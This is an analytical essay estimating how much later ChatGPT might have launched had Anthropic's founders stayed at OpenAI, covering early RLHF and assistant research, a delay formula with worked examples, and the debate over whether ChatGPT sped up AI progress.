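Anthropic's first assistant was an ordinary language model with a long prompt. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's message so that the model would continue in the same way. Askell and colleagues then used "context distillation" to make the prompt unnecessary. They trained a new model to give a text nearly the same probability without the prompt as the original model gave it with the prompt, and measured the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

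The same paper included preparatory work for RLHF. It compared models that imitate good answers with preference models, which learn to tell better answers from worse ones. Preference models did much better when answers could be ranked by quality, as with summaries, but not when answers were simply right or wrong.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was already using RLHF on its largest model. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and followed the steps that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, training on about 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. In 85 per cent of comparisons, raters preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

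Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Nearly half of the prompts were requests to generate text, such as a story. OpenAI was therefore training its model mainly on what customers already used it for, which was seldom chat.

Anthropic had no customers, so it paid people to converse with its models. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful one or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these choices. If the model scores one reply Δ points above another, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−Δ), or about 73 per cent for a one-point lead.

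They collected the conversations in stages, using a better assistant each time:

- The distilled model produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness.
- A version that usually wrote 16 replies and kept those the preference model liked best added 52,000 and 2,000.
- Models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated roughly every week for about five weeks, added another 22,000 for helpfulness.

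By April 2022, at least seven months before ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic therefore had a general assistant trained on long conversations. Schulman's team at OpenAI was only beginning its work with GPT-3.5, so the group that had left was ahead in dialogue.

### How much of the lead belonged to the leavers

InstructGPT is good evidence that OpenAI could do without the group. It came out before Anthropic's RLHF assistant and used a model more than three times as large. But two of the paper's 20 authors, Amanda Askell and Paul Christiano, had contributed before leaving OpenAI. Askell went to Anthropic, and Christiano, one of the main authors, went to the Alignment Research Center.

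The people who left OpenAI did not build the lead alone either. Anthropic's first assistant paper had 22 authors, of whom at least ten had worked at OpenAI and up to twelve had not. Users who named departing employees in the thread about Dario's exit did not mention Yuntao Bai or Andy Jones, the RLHF paper's first two authors. If the Amodeis had stayed, OpenAI would not automatically have gained the people who came from elsewhere, and it might have had fewer people for the same project.

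OpenAI also benefited from research the group did after leaving. Ouyang and colleagues borrowed the aim of making models "helpful, honest, and harmless" from Askell and colleagues, and Anthropic publicly released its helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues say their method differed from InstructGPT's in having no step for imitating written answers, using larger preference models, and training the assistant to avoid harm as well as to help. OpenAI could have copied any of these changes from the paper by the spring of 2022.

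On the other hand, the group lost time by leaving. It had to hire staff and train its own language models, none of them as large as GPT-3. At OpenAI it could have started with GPT-3 in January 2021 and used the company's computers and contractors, so it might have had a conversational assistant by the end of that year.

### Whether they would have chosen dialogue at OpenAI

The group may have worked on a chatbot only because it had founded a company. A new laboratory needs a project that everyone can share. The chatbot was such a project, and the group's first paper had 22 authors. If they had stayed at OpenAI, Brown and Mann might have spent 2021 preparing GPT-4, Chris Olah studying the inside of neural networks, and Dario managing all of research.

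Their published reasons for choosing dialogue do not depend on being at a new company, though. Askell and colleagues wanted a general assistant because people could probe it however they liked and so find more of its faults. Bai and colleagues added that almost any text task can take the form of a conversation, and that people find conversation familiar, which makes the replies easier to judge. Dario had similar ideas at OpenAI. In 2019 he told Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

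So somebody in the group would probably have worked on dialogue at OpenAI, though it is less likely that nearly all of them would have. They would have had to compete for computing time with GPT-4, which Dario would presumably have wanted to speed up, and with customers who mostly wanted the model to write things.

### From a working model to a launch

In 2022 OpenAI left its chat model unreleased for months, mostly because few people there were keen to release it. If the model had been ready earlier, it might just have gone unreleased for longer.

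The timing could have made a difference, however. A chatbot ready in April would have been OpenAI's most impressive system for about four months, until GPT-4 finished training. During those months, nobody could have argued that OpenAI already had a much better model and should wait a little to release that instead.

But OpenAI usually sold its new models to developers. When it found that people strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, it offered the new models through the API rather than opening a free chatbot. It would probably have done the same with a conversational model in the spring of 2022, and an API release would not have counted as a launch. A developer might then have built a popular chatbot on the model and shown Altman how much demand there was for one.

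The group would also have had views on whether to release its own work. Altman could have overruled them more easily than they could have stopped him, but he would have needed their help to fix and improve the model after launch. An objection from the chatbot's makers would also have been harder to dismiss than one from colleagues in another department. In version C they could have kept it private, as they did with Claude.

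An earlier launch would have been less likely in Version A, in which only the siblings stayed. OpenAI would have kept Dario's experience training large models and Daniela's experience managing engineers, but Brown, Mann, Kaplan and McCandlish would have been building the rival's assistant.

The talent effect is therefore largest in version B, where the whole group stays and Altman still decides. Even there, Anthropic's lead of several months is a poor measure of the effect, because OpenAI had more trouble deciding to launch a chatbot than making one. A launch in the spring or summer of 2022 is possible but unlikely. It is more likely that the group would have brought GPT-4 forward by some weeks, along with the date by which OpenAI expected to offer a chatbot anyway.

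## How long the delay might have been

An earlier launch is unlikely, but it would have come months before November 2022. Even a small chance of one therefore takes a good deal off the delay we should expect. A simple formula combines it with the other two effects:

D = (1 − e)(r × W + a × d) − e × s

D is the average delay in days, and the inputs are:

- e, the chance that OpenAI would have launched a chatbot early because it had kept the researchers who built Claude, and s, the number of days before 30 November that it would have done so
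- r, the chance that the November date depended on the rumour about Anthropic, and W, the wait until the later date OpenAI had in mind, which is 104 days if that date was 14 March 2023
- a, the chance that the Amodeis would have imposed a further delay, and d, the length of that delay in days

The rivalry effect is r × W, the restraint effect is a × d, and the talent effect is e × s. The formula multiplies the rivalry and restraint delays by 1 − e because they could only have occurred if OpenAI hadn't already launched.

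### A worked example

Nobody has measured these inputs, so the values here are assumptions that roughly fit the evidence, and other values could also be reasonable. For version B, in which the whole group stays and Anthropic never exists, the assumed values are e = 0.2, s = 120, r = 0.6, a = 0.2 and d = 90.

1. The rivalry effect is 0.6 × 104, or 62.4 days.
2. The restraint effect is 0.2 × 90, or 18 days, which brings the total to 80.4.
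3. There is a 0.8 chance that OpenAI had not launched early, and 0.8 × 80.4 is 64.3 days.
4. The talent effect is 0.2 × 120, or 24 days. Subtracting it leaves about 40 days.

A delay of 40 days would put the launch on 9 January 2023.

In version A, where only the siblings stay, OpenAI can still hear a rumour about a rival, so r = 0. It also loses most of the researchers, so e drops to 0.05. With the other inputs unchanged, the average delay is 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 120, which is about 11 days. That is probably too long, because the siblings' objections to GPT-3 in 2020 seem to have failed because of a rumour about Google. If we lower a to 0.1, the average delay is less than three days.

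Version C gives the Amodeis a real say over releases, which might raise a to 0.6. It might also lower e to 0.1, because they could have kept their own group's chatbot private. With those values, the average delay is about 93 days.

### What the average hides

None of the outcomes in the example is a launch in January. If r and a are independent, the same inputs for version B give five possible outcomes.

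| What happens | Launch date | Delay in days | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches early | 2 August 2022 | −120 | 20% |
| Nothing changes | 30 November 2022 | 0 | 26% |
| Only the Amodeis delay the launch | 28 February 2023 | 90 | 6% |
| OpenAI waits for GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 104 | 38% |
| OpenAI waits for GPT-4 and the Amodeis add a delay | 12 June 2023 | 194 | 10% |

The most likely single outcomes are a launch in March 2023, no change from November 2022, and a launch in summer 2022. The average falls between them because it combines long delays with a much earlier launch.

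A June launch is probably less likely than its probability in the table, because Bing chat would have put pressure on OpenAI to launch sooner. If an objection could not have lengthened the wait for GPT-4, the average delay falls from 40 days to 32.

The chance that ChatGPT would have launched later is 54 per cent. That chance drops below half once e passes about 0.26, even though the average delay is still positive at that point.

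### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were in the example.

| Input | Evidence that bears on it | Range tried | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | Anthropic's lead in dialogue, and OpenAI's reluctance to release its own chat model | 0.05 to 0.4 | 70 to 0 days |
| s | The dates of Anthropic's first assistants | 60 to 210 days | 52 to 22 days |
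| r | The reports of a rumour, and OpenAI's other reasons to launch | 0.3 to 0.8 | 15 to 57 days |
| W | OpenAI's plans for GPT-4 | 47 to 150 days | 13 to 62 days |
| a | The disputes over GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 30 to 62 days |
| d | The time Anthropic held Claude back | 14 to 180 days | 28 to 55 days |

The evidence for r is the most direct, because four people linked Altman's order to Anthropic's chatbot in the Reuters report that BNN Bloomberg republished. But r also requires that nothing else would have made OpenAI launch at about the same time. If there is a 75 per cent chance that the rumour triggered the order, and an 80 per cent chance that OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, r is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. It would be much lower if the holidays and the wish for feedback would have been enough to prompt the launch.

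The New York Times column that The Seattle Times reprinted puts the planned release in "early 2023", which could mean January. A launch in mid-January would make W about 47 days and the average delay 13 days. W would also be shorter if the researchers who stayed had helped finish GPT-4 sooner, which is more likely than a mid-January launch. If they had saved three weeks, the average delay would be 30 days.

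The value of 0.2 for a is close to the 22 per cent chance, in the earlier illustration, that the Amodeis would have known in time, objected and prevailed. The 90 days for d match the shorter estimate of how long Anthropic held Claude back. The comparison with Anthropic is loose, because its wait ended when a competitor launched, whereas a delay at OpenAI would have ended when Altman lost patience.

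We have the least evidence for e, which requires guessing whether OpenAI would have released a chatbot it never had, at a time when it normally sold its new models to developers. We can estimate the other inputs from actual events, such as a change of plan at OpenAI or Anthropic keeping a chatbot private.

The average delay also depends heavily on e, falling by 20 days for every increase of 0.1. It reaches zero when e equals 80.4 ÷ (80.4 + 120), or about 0.40, and above that the formula gives an earlier launch. If r is only 0.3, the delay reaches zero at 0.29 instead. An early launch is unlikely enough that e is probably below both figures, but no document or testimony rules out a higher value.

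### Whether a delay of weeks or months would have mattered

Google declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT, according to the column in The Seattle Times, and the Chinese company Baidu prepared a similar chatbot for March. A delay would have changed less if GPT-4 had soon set off the same race.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his RLHF work at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was his manager. A critic in the comments whom Christiano calls Oliver, presumably Oliver Habryka, guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replied that ChatGPT made such an impression because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this anyway, "probably at the GPT-4 release". He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

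The two also estimated how much ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Christiano thought AGI would come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. His critic thought ChatGPT had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano's estimate fits the March outcome well, since he expected GPT-4 to draw attention to AI instead. By his estimate, launching ChatGPT 104 days later would have delayed AGI by a month at most, while his critic's figures imply that it might have delayed AGI by most of those 104 days. Both were guessing, and Christiano had a reason to think RLHF had done little harm, because he had helped to develop it.

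Microsoft's plans support Christiano's view. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing, writes in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* that OpenAI shared its next model in the summer of 2022 and that this inspired the team to explore adding it to Bing. So one of the two companies in the race had begun work before ChatGPT came out. But Bing chat might have made a worse first impression than ChatGPT did. Microsoft soon had to limit the length of conversations because long ones could confuse the model or produce a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft also said at the launch that the model drew on lessons from ChatGPT, so without ChatGPT it might have been even worse.

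Even a lasting delay might have been worth little. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an "overhang", in which people underestimate AI for longer and progress then speeds up abruptly when they notice. The same could have happened if OpenAI had kept its chatbot private. He also expected most of the useful safety work to come later, when researchers had more dangerous systems to study, so a month gained then would be more valuable than one gained in 2022. Amodei valued the few months more highly. According to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, he also used the word "overhang" to describe Anthropic's unreleased lead.

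Christiano's critic worried less about the lost weeks than about a race between Google and Microsoft, which he thought would make AI harder to regulate. A March launch would have prevented that race only if something had made the two companies more cautious over the winter, and Microsoft had already had OpenAI's next model for months.
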